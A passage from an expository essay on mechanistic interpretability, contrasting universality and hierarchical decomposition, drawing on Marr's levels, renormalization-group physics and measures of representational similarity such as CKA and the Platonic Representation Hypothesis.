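# Universality and hierarchical decomposition as ways of understanding neural networks

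## What would it mean to understand a trained neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers called weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights, using examples, until the program does its task well. Neural networks recognise objects in photographs and run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight, repeat any calculation exactly, and change any number partway through a calculation to see what happens. Yet for all but the smallest networks, nobody can explain from the weights why the network behaves as it does. Interpretability research tries to explain this behaviour, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the explanation in the network's internal workings.

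The code that defines a neural network is much easier to understand than the trained network. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that a network that can learn to recognise objects can be defined in fewer than a hundred lines of code, which students can follow. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights, and neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew could say how it tells a cat from a dog. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes much the same situation, in which people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

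The data on a trained neural network are already complete, so collecting more would not help explain it. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) used artificial networks to ask neuroscientists what would count as understanding if one knew every connection, the activity of every neuron and the whole history of training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science" for this reason. Its researchers have the mathematics in full and must run experiments to find out what it means, whereas physicists look for the mathematics behind what they observe.

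### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier, the input is the brightness of each pixel and the output is a score for each kind of object. The network computes its output in a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into a new list. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The numbers that come out of a layer are called activations, and they vary with the input.

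A neuron is one unit of a hidden layer, a layer between the input and the output. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. With that function, inputs 2 and 3, weights 1 and −0.5, and a constant of 0, the sum is 0.5 and so is the activation. If the inputs are 2 and 5 instead, the sum is −0.5 and the activation is 0. A large network performs a great many steps, but hardly any of them are more difficult than this.

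Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The weights start at random values. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times, and nobody picks the final values. The network's learned mapping is the function from inputs to outputs that it computes at the end of training.

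A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the order of its training examples. Training the same design with two different seeds produces different weights, even when the two networks give nearly the same answers. Some of this difference is trivial, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights without changing the mapping the network has learned.

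The transformer is the design behind today's chat assistants. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token position. That running list is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it, in two steps. If $h_\ell$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, Barez and colleagues write the layer as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

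where they leave out a rescaling step for simplicity. The attention term, Attn, is the work of several attention heads side by side. A head moves information between positions. It computes two short lists of numbers at each position, a query and a key, and the better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more information the head copies from the second position to the first. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one table of weights, applies the nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second table. The neurons of a transformer are the units between those two multiplications.

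Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final stream equals the token's starting values plus everything the heads and MLP blocks added. This raises the question of how much each part contributed to an answer, which the sum alone is not enough to determine because what a late block adds depends on what earlier parts have already added.

Heads and neurons are parts of the design, but an explanation usually needs to mention something else, such as a curve in one corner of the image or the fact that a word is a name. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Researchers often take it to be a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of the activations in a layer. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons, and researchers train sparse autoencoders, a second kind of network, to separate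 them. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing a feature's strength must change the associated behaviour.

A circuit is a small subgraph of the network's computation, made up of features or components and the connections between them, that researchers think produces a given behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1, where a neuron in a middle layer detects cars. Its weights show that it responds when earlier features detect windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

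### Two routes to an explanation

*Zoom In* made three claims: features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits; and analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks (universality). Olah and colleagues called all three "deliberately speculative" and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They had only "anecdotal" evidence for universality. Detectors for curves, and for places where a smooth area meets a finely patterned one, had turned up in several image networks of different design. If universality held, they thought, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. Research on circuits could survive without it, but researchers would have to pick a few important networks and study each from scratch.

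One way to explain neural networks starts from that third claim. Researchers train or collect many networks, look for properties that recur in them, and try to explain those properties. Strong universality means that the same internal representations recur, while weak universality means that the same algorithm or computational pattern recurs in different representations. Barez and colleagues find the weak claim better supported.

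The other route, hierarchical decomposition, stays inside one network. It explains a computation as a set of subproblems, each of which may split into simpler ones. For example, detecting a car can be split into detecting windows and wheels, and one can then ask how the network detects a wheel. At each level, researchers look for the few parts that account for most of a measured behaviour. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the work as three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. A mistake in the first step undermines the other two. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, warn that if the parts are badly chosen, even perfect descriptions of them will not add up to an explanation of the whole, and that nothing guarantees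 that a network's layers are the right parts.

Universality in this sense is unrelated to the universal approximation theorem, which concerns capacity. A network with a single hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, so suitable weights exist. The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent finds them, or whether training from two different seeds leads to the same solution. If anything, this capacity makes agreement between networks more surprising, because it leaves room for many different ways to compute the same answers.

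### Three levels of description

Two networks can be alike in one respect and different in another, so the claim that they "do the same thing" is incomplete unless it specifies the respect. Researchers usually do this with a scheme borrowed from the study of vision. In *Vision*, the computational neuroscientist David Marr (1982) used the example of the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. He thought it pointless to try to understand the method by studying the transistors of the computer that runs it.

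Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be understood. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers its physical form. His example was a supermarket cash register, which adds prices (computational), works digit by digit with carrying (algorithmic), and uses wires and transistors (implementation). A child adding with a pencil may follow the same procedure without that hardware.

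Sorting a list shows how two systems can match at one level but differ at another. Insertion sort moves along the list 4, 2, 3, 1 and puts each number in its place among those before it, which gives 2, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 1, then 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts the halves into 2, 4 and 1, 3, and combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. The two procedures match at the computational level because they produce the same output for every list, but they differ at the algorithmic level. A laptop running merge sort and a librarian doing it with index cards match at both of these levels and differ only in physical form.

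We can't tell from the sorted lists alone which procedure produced them, but we can if we interrupt the sorting. Just before the final step, insertion sort has reached 2, 3, 4, 1 and merge sort has reached 2, 4, 1, 3. Long lists also distinguish the two procedures. On a thousand numbers in reverse order, insertion sort can need about half a million comparisons and merge sort fewer than ten thousand. Marr made the general point that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways near the limits of their performance.

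The top and bottom levels of a trained network are mostly known. People wrote the training objective, though the learned mapping may depart from it, and the implementation is arithmetic on known hardware. We lack the middle level, the algorithm. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without some interpretation, one can only call the forward pass (the complete run from input to output) "the algorithm", which explains nothing.

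Researchers do not fully agree on where circuits belong in the scheme. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) put them at the implementation level, by analogy with circuits in the brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put a network's step-by-step mechanism at the algorithmic level and only the matrix arithmetic at the implementation level. Their placement fits the sorting example better, since a circuit is meant to reveal the procedure.

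Marr's middle level covers both representation and algorithm. Strong universality requires networks to have matching representations, while weak universality requires only that they use the same algorithm. Neither requires the same weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion about universality to comparisons that mix such levels.

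### Four tests of an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. This definition and older ideas from the philosophy of science yield four tests.

The first is prediction. An explanation should hold for inputs that weren't used to make it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare this to separating training data from test data in machine learning. Some successful predictions don't require looking inside a network. For example, language models learn to predict the next token, so they should produce common answers more reliably than rare ones, even when frequency is irrelevant to the task. Ku and colleagues report this pattern in GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When it counted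 the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. The prediction was correct, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 counts.

The second test is therefore intervention. The explanation should let someone predict what a change inside the network will do. The change may be an edit to a weight or an ablation, which replaces a part's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Olah and colleagues held that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They also set all the weights of curve detectors by hand to match their explanation, and the result behaved much like the original. Gauderis and colleagues describe the distinction behind this test, between explanations that match a model's outputs and explanations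 that also match its internal steps. If a program runs merge sort, an explanation that describes it as insertion sort would match every output but get the internal steps wrong.

A complete record of the network's arithmetic passes both tests perfectly. One can rerun it on any input, with any change, and get the exact answer. It fails on brevity, the third test, which requires an explanation to be much shorter than the network. (Lillicrap and Kording doubt that networks for complicated tasks allow any such description.) A short account with a long list of exceptions gains nothing, so Gauderis and colleagues count both in bits:

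$$\text{total length} = \text{length of the explanation} + \text{length of the corrections it needs}.$$

They then look for the simplest explanation whose errors stay under a chosen limit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that brevity is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) therefore defines understanding as having a mental model that captures the structure of a domain and helps to predict and compress the data in it.

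The fourth test is whether the explanation transfers to other networks, at least those trained from other seeds and ideally those with other designs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an old contrast from philosophy between laws and coincidences. It is a law that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure, but it would be a coincidence if every member of a certain school board in 1964 were bald. A circuit found in one network could likewise be a coincidence of its seed. The explanation would still be true of that network, so failing this test limits how widely an explanation applies but doesn't refute it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four families of methods and found that researchers often neglect simplicity and general principles, which correspond to the third and fourth tests.

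The universality approach aims at transfer, since it starts from what recurs across networks, and it helps with brevity because one description can cover many of them. Finding a recurring property is not enough to pass the intervention test, because two networks may represent the same property when only one of them uses it. Decomposition aims at intervention and brevity. Researchers ablate parts of a network to see what changes and keep only the main contributors, but this does not ensure that the result holds for a network trained from a second seed. Neither approach guarantees prediction on new inputs, so researchers have to check their explanation on inputs they did not use to find it.

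## Why would a property shared by many networks explain any one of them?

Researchers who study what networks have in common rely on a general argument. If many systems behave alike despite differing in detail, those details do not matter to the behaviour, so an explanation can leave them out and mention only what the systems share. For instance, if image classifiers trained from a hundred seeds all contain curve detectors, a network does not need any particular set of starting weights to develop them. The reason must lie in something all hundred share, such as the training images, the design or the learning rule.

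Each step of this argument can fail. A detail that varies between systems may still matter within each of them. Merge sort and insertion sort produce the same sorted list, but an explanation of how a given computer sorted its list has to mention the procedure it used. Systems also tend to share many properties that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. For example, the hundred classifiers might all have come from one laboratory. It therefore helps to know why the differing details don't affect the behaviour, and people have worked this out for some cases in probability theory and physics.

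### Averaging and the bell curve

The central limit theorem is the simplest such case. The sum of many independent random quantities with the same distribution, once centred and rescaled, approaches a bell curve, or Gaussian, as the number of quantities grows. This holds whatever the shape of the original distribution, as long as its variance (a measure of spread) is finite.

Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, treat the theorem as one small step repeated many times. The step takes two independent copies of a quantity, $X$ and $X'$, adds them and divides by $\sqrt{2}$:

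$$X_{\text{new}} = \frac{X + X'}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Ten steps combine 1,024 of the original quantities. The shape of a distribution can be described by a series of numbers called cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth how heavy its tails are. Cumulants of independent quantities add up, so adding two copies doubles every cumulant. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ then divides the cumulant of order $r$ by $2^{r/2}$. If $\kappa_r^{(n)}$ stands for that cumulant after $n$ steps, then

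$$\kappa_r^{(n+1)} = 2^{1-r/2}\,\kappa_r^{(n)}.$$

The mean would grow with each step, so one subtracts it at the start. The variance stays the same. Each step reduces the third cumulant to about 71% of its value and the fourth to 50%, and higher ones shrink even faster. The distribution therefore approaches a Gaussian, in which every cumulant above the second is zero.

A coin pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a lottery ticket pays 2 with probability 1/5 and −1/2 otherwise. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the coin's third and fourth cumulants are 0 and −2, while the ticket's are 1.5 and 0.25. After ten steps, the coin's are 0 and about −0.002, and the ticket's are about 0.047 and 0.0002, so the two sums follow almost the same bell curve. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) calls the higher cumulants "irrelevant", a term from physics, because they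 shrink with each step.

The calculation shows which details disappear, how fast, and under what conditions, so nobody has to infer from examples that they don't matter. One of the conditions is finite variance. Distributions other than the Gaussian also keep their shape under repeated addition and rescaling, but *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* notes that they all have infinite variance.

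### Fluids and magnets

Physicists use the word universality for a more surprising case. In a sealed vessel, liquid water and its vapour can exist side by side. As they get hotter, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until at 647 kelvin and 22.9 megapascals the difference disappears. This is water's critical point. Carbon dioxide reaches its own at 304 kelvin and 7.2 megapascals. Yet just below the critical temperature $T_c$, the difference in density follows the same law in both fluids, as the philosopher of physics Batterman (2017) explains in *Universality and RG Explanations*:

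$$\rho_{\text{liquid}} - \rho_{\text{vapour}} \;\propto\; \left(\frac{T_c - T}{T_c}\right)^{\beta},$$

with the same exponent $\beta$. Some magnets obey it too. A magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature, and in uniaxial magnets, whose atoms point one of two ways along a single axis, the loss follows the same law with the same exponent. A single model, the three-dimensional Ising model, describes the critical points of water and of these magnets, according to *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024).

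Measurements mostly support this. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* lists a $\beta$ of 0.326 ± 0.003 for hydrogen and 0.333 ± 0.008 for germane, a gas of germanium and hydrogen. It also lists several very precise measurements well above the theoretical value. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* compares results for fluids, fluid mixtures and uniaxial magnets and finds that they "substantially agree", with small discrepancies.

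The central limit theorem cannot explain the agreement because it assumes independence. Near a critical point, droplets of vapour sit inside larger droplets of liquid, which sit inside still larger regions of vapour, so even distant molecules are correlated. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) describes a simplified model in which the variance diverges at the critical point and the limit is no longer Gaussian.

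The renormalization group is a method that handles such cases with a step that resembles the averaging above. In the Ising model, a magnet is a grid of spins that each point up or down, and neighbouring spins tend to align. For a flat grid, the method divides the spins into blocks of nine and replaces each block with one spin that points the way the majority did. It then shrinks the new grid to the old spacing, chooses new interaction strengths so that the new grid behaves like a coarse version of the old one, and repeats the process.

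Each repetition turns one set of interaction strengths into another. Two magnets at their critical points may start with different sets, for example because spins in one of them also interact with their next-nearest neighbours. Repetition brings both to the same set, called a fixed point, which further repetitions leave unchanged. The Gaussian is also a fixed point, of the averaging step. For the magnets, the exponent $\beta$ depends only on how the step behaves near the fixed point, so all the systems that end up there have the same $\beta$ and form a universality class.

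Batterman names two properties that determine the class: the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes at the critical point (in a uniaxial magnet, up and down are interchangeable). In a two-dimensional Ising magnet, $\beta$ is 1/8, so halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces the magnetisation to about 92% of its value, compared with about 80% in three dimensions.

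Details that don't affect the exponent still affect other properties. Water's critical temperature is more than twice that of carbon dioxide because their molecules differ, and their shared universality class doesn't explain the difference in temperature.

### Is it enough to list the common features?

Philosophers disagree about what provides the explanation in these cases. In 2014, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discussed models that are little more than caricatures, including one that represents a fluid as particles hopping on a hexagonal grid. No real fluid is like this, but the model correctly reproduces how a fluid's speed varies across a pipe. The usual account is that the model explains the flow because it shares certain features with real fluids, such as conservation of momentum. Batterman and Rice argued that one must also explain why those features are necessary for the behaviour,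 why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share the features. They held that one can answer these questions using the renormalization group.

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raised three objections to Batterman and Rice's account. First, if the model explains the fluid because both belong to one universality class, then the fluid should explain the model equally well, but scientists don't explain simple models by pointing to messy real systems. Second, reaching the same fixed point is a feature the systems share, so Batterman and Rice seem to have returned to the account they rejected. Third, an explanation that appeals to a symmetry can be complete without explaining why the symmetry holds.

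McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replied that Lange wanted to explain one particular fluid, while Batterman and Rice wanted to explain a pattern across many. Batterman makes a similar point by citing the physicist Michael Fisher, who remarked that even if a large enough computer solved the quantum-mechanical equations for a material and produced the right exponent, we still wouldn't understand why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry. Similarly, a complete record of a neural network's arithmetic wouldn't explain why the network shares a property with many others.

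Lange is right that every explanation has to stop somewhere, but a list of common features doesn't separate the ones that matter from the ones that happen to be there. For neural networks, separating them is the main difficulty. The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), proposes starting with a full causal account of an event and making the account as abstract as possible while it still implies that the event happens, or at least that it is very likely. The factors that remain are the ones that make a difference. The standard explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, ignores collisions between molecules because the law would hold with or without them. Likewise, if a system ends up in the same state wherever it starts, an explanation of that state should omit the path. If training produced the same circuit from every seed, an explanation of the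 circuit should omit the seed.

Strevens also argues that explaining a regularity and explaining any single instance of it involve the same causal mechanism. To explain the instance, we just add its particular starting conditions. On his view, if we know why networks in general develop curve detectors, we know most of why a particular network did. The review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Strevens wants explanations to balance generality against accuracy but gives no adequate way to measure either, which leaves it unclear how much detail to remove.

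### A physics of deep learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) apply the argument from universality to neural networks. They expect a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would use the design, the data and the learning rule to predict coarse statistics of training and of the trained networks. They reason that if large models learn universal mechanisms, then behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what those systems all have in common, and should be simpler to describe than any single model.

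One of their examples concerns the curvature of the loss, which is the error that training reduces. If the loss is a valley with curvature $a$, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta a$ at every step. If $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away than before. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20, and a curvature of 21 gives a factor of −1.1. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which three network designs learned to classify small images, using all the training examples at every step. In each design, the greatest curvature rose during training and then hovered near $2/\eta$. The limit comes from the learning rule, which all three designs shared. Training doesn't diverge at the limit because the oscillations push the network towards flatter regions. Theorists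 cannot yet explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

Networks with different designs can also learn nearly the same mapping. Simon and colleagues cite work on diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Models built on a convolutional network and on a transformer produced nearly identical images when they started from the same noise. Simon and colleagues conclude that the designs have similar inductive biases, meaning that they favour the same solutions among the many that would fit the training data. But this result concerns only outputs. The models might still compute the same image in different ways, just as two sorting programs can sort a list by different methods.

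The data have common properties too. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method can generalise well on arbitrary data, so a method that succeeds with images, sound and text must exploit something they share. In many images and sounds, patterns get weaker as they get finer, following a power law. Word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and both images and text have a hierarchical structure.

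Separately trained networks also form similar internal representations, at least by some measures. In simplified networks, theorists can show why, much as they can for the bell curve. If a network has enough random, fixed features, then by the law of large numbers, the average that measures how similarly it represents two inputs is almost the same for every seed. In networks without the nonlinear function, the similarity follows from a bias in gradient descent. Other proofs cover networks that reach the best possible solution on suitable data. For the large networks used in practice, Simon and colleagues offer only evidence that the similarity comes from structure in the data. The analogy with physics is weakest here, because nobody has a calculation like the renormalization group that shows which details of such a network can be ignored.

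Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics deals with quantities such as curvature and average error, and is too low-level to determine what a feature means. Interpretability deals with meaning but is still largely qualitative. They hope that learning mechanics will better support interpretability's assumptions, such as the assumption that a circuit occupies a small part of a network, and explain how circuits form during training. Interpretability would in turn give theorists definite phenomena to explain.

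They caution that the range of settings in which representations converge is unknown, and that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Most large-scale statistics of networks don't seem to obey any simple law. They expect their theory to fail for many small or hand-built networks, and they think that extending it to large language models will take considerable time.

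### Shared data and single answers

Networks may resemble one another simply because they learned from the same data. If every picture of a horse in a collection of photographs carried the same watermark, classifiers trained on it from a hundred different seeds might all learn to detect the watermark. Their agreement would be real, but it would come from a quirk of that collection. To test for this, researchers have to change the data while keeping the design fixed, and vice versa. Simon and colleagues cite similar representations in networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and on Places-365, a collection of scenes. This makes it less likely that the similarity comes from a quirk of one collection, although both consist of photographs that people chose to take.

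Simon and colleagues accept that studying networks may ultimately mean studying the structure of data, and they argue that we need a theory of data as well as a theory of how networks learn from it. This seems right, but it changes what the shared property explains. If curve detectors recur because photographs are full of curves, we know why a network has them, but we still have to look inside the network to see how it computes them.

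Explaining a regularity across networks may not explain why one network gave a particular answer. In Batterman's example, we need to know why the differences between drops don't matter to explain why all rainbows have the same spacing of colours, but to explain one particular rainbow, we may need to know about the drops in that shower. Suppose that two classifiers share a circuit that detects cars from windows and wheels, but one labels a certain van a car and the other labels it a bus. An explanation of why they disagree has to mention something that differs between them, and the argument from universality sets such differences aside. Strevens's account allows for them because it adds starting conditions to the shared mechanism, but for a trained network those conditions may include millions of weights.

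Comparison with other networks can still help explain a single network, because it shows what is unusual about it. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* proposes studying all the networks that could solve a given task, to separate the properties they share from accidents of learning. One example is the network that controls the cell cycle in yeast. An enormous number of possible networks would produce the same cycle. Only 3% of them are more robust than yeast's, which suggests that evolution favoured robustness, and biologists could not have learned this from yeast's network alone.

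## Do separately trained networks represent the same things?

A property that many networks share can help explain each of them, but researchers first have to show that the networks share it. The result depends on how they compare the networks, because a neuron-by-neuron comparison can miss a match even when two networks hold exactly the same information.

Suppose that two networks each have a layer of two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and that both process pictures of four objects:

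| Object | Activations in network A | Activations in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Red cube | 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| Blue ball | −1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Blue cube | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 |

Networks A and B hold the same information, even though no neuron in one responds like any neuron in the other. In network A, the first neuron gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In network B, neither neuron gives the colour or the shape on its own. B's first neuron is positive for the red ball, negative for the blue cube and zero for the other two objects. But if we plot each object's two activations as a point, B's points are A's points turned by 45 degrees. To read the colour from B, we subtract the second activation from the first and divide by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives 1 for both red objects and −1 for both blue ones. The next layer's weights can do this as easily as they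 can read A's first neuron.

### Three measures of similarity

The oldest measure compares individual neurons. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs and compute the correlation between each neuron in one and each neuron in the other. A correlation of 1 means the two activations rise and fall together perfectly. In the example, A's colour neuron has a correlation of 0.71 with one of B's neurons and −0.71 with the other. If a rotation evenly mixed 100 uncorrelated neurons instead of two, every correlation would shrink to a magnitude of 0.1, and the networks would look unrelated.

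Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this problem by comparing inputs instead of neurons. We first subtract each neuron's average activation. Let $x_i$ be the resulting list of activations for input $i$ in the first network, and $y_i$ the list in the second. The similarity of inputs $i$ and $j$ is $K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$ in the first network and $L_{ij} = y_i \cdot y_j$ in the second, where the dot means that we multiply the lists entry by entry and add the products. The linear form of CKA is then

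$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA equals 1 when the two tables of similarities are proportional. In the example, both networks give a similarity of 2 for an object with itself, 0 for two objects that differ in one respect and −2 for two that differ in both, so CKA is 1. The similarities are dot products, so rotating the activations never changes them.

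Nearest-neighbour overlap keeps even less. For each input $i$, we list the $k$ other inputs with the most similar activations in the first network, do the same in the second, and count how many inputs are on both lists. If that count is $m_i$, the score for all $n$ inputs is the average shared fraction:

$$S = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{nk}.$$

A score of 1 means every input has the same neighbours in both networks. Unrelated networks score about $k/(n-1)$ by chance. This measure ignores how far away the neighbours are, so it can be high even when every distance differs between the two networks. CKA and neighbour overlap can both compare networks of different widths. They can also compare networks that take different kinds of input, as long as the inputs come in pairs, such as a picture and its caption.

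### Matching neurons across seeds

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared four image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds and had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (58.65% to 58.84%). They paired each unit in one network with the most correlated unit in the same layer of another. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from almost 1 to about 0.3, so some units had nearly perfect counterparts and others had no close counterpart. On average, the matches were best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

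When Li and colleagues allowed each unit only one partner, some matches became much worse. They suggested that one network might use six units for faces where another uses five, which would leave one unit without a partner. They concluded that groups of units in different networks span the same small subspaces, although the individual units differ. Combinations of the units in one group can therefore reproduce the units in the other. The same happens with the coloured objects above.

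Nine years later, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, repeated the exercise on transformers. They took five copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, that other researchers had trained from different seeds, and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text. Large networks have so many neurons that some will correlate by accident. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues also mixed the neurons in each layer of the other networks at random, roughly a random rotation, and measured how well each neuron matched the mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is

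$$\varrho_i = \text{average over the other networks of}\;\left(\max_j \rho_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}\right),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ and $\bar\rho_{ij}$ its correlation with mixture $j$. They called a neuron universal if the excess was above 0.5, and said that no threshold is principled.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one medium-sized GPT-2 passed, a little over 1%, compared with 4.16% in a small GPT-2. The networks shared a design and training data, which made matches more likely, so Gurnee and colleagues expected these figures to be a rough upper limit on how many neurons would recur in networks that differed more. A neuron with a good match in one of the other networks usually had a good match in all of them.

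The few universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. They were mostly inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing. Some responded to a particular letter, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical text. One late neuron lowered the probability that the next token would be a number between 1700 and 2050, a range that covers most years mentioned in text. Searching for neurons that recur across networks was therefore a good way to find ones that people can understand, as Olah and colleagues had hoped. But the other 95% or more of neurons may still carry shared information, because the test counts a rotated copy of a layer as a failure.

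### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went much further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on different kinds of input are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, the shadows are the pictures and sentences used to train the networks.

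Huh and colleagues first tested the claim on 78 vision models, using nearest-neighbour overlap on photographs of scenes. Models that did well on more of the tasks in a standard benchmark resembled one another more closely than weak models did. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model were also among its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the best score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

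They suggested three causes of convergence. A representation that serves many tasks has to satisfy more constraints than one that serves a few, so fewer representations will work. Larger networks can represent more functions and are more likely to come close to the best solution, if there is one. And training seems to favour simple solutions, which would keep a large network from finding an elaborate one of its own. None of these causes requires the networks to see the same data, although overlapping data would also promote convergence.

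Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised world made of separate events. A network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. At its best, such a network makes the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together. Two things that occur together eight times as often as chance would have a similarity of $\log 8$, or about 2.1. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and each picture or sentence could have come from only one event, then pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do. A network trained on either would learn the same table of similarities. Huh and colleagues illustrated this with colours. Representations learned from which colours appear together in images,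 and from which colour words appear together in text, both roughly reproduced how people perceive colours as alike.

Real pictures and captions do not correspond one to one. A sentence can't convey everything about a solar eclipse, and Huh and colleagues found it hard to think of a picture that means "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expected image and text networks to converge only on the information that pictures and text share. In a first test, longer captions increased the agreement between the networks.

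### Wider networks and denser data

Similarity scores can rise for reasons unrelated to what networks have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two such reasons, both of which raise scores more for large models.

Wider layers get higher CKA scores by chance. If two layers of width $d$ contain only independent random numbers, their CKA on $n$ inputs is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.33 for a width of 512 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096. Random lists of numbers this long are nearly perpendicular to each other, so each input resembles only itself in both networks, and the two tables of similarities between inputs match. Activations of real networks are less spread out than random numbers, but the bias still grows with width. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model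 with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers offer 768 pairs, while two 10-layer models offer 100, so the deeper models' best score tends to be higher by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures. They recomputed the best score over all pairs of layers for many shuffles and found a threshold $\tau$ that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time. The corrected score is

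$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right),$$

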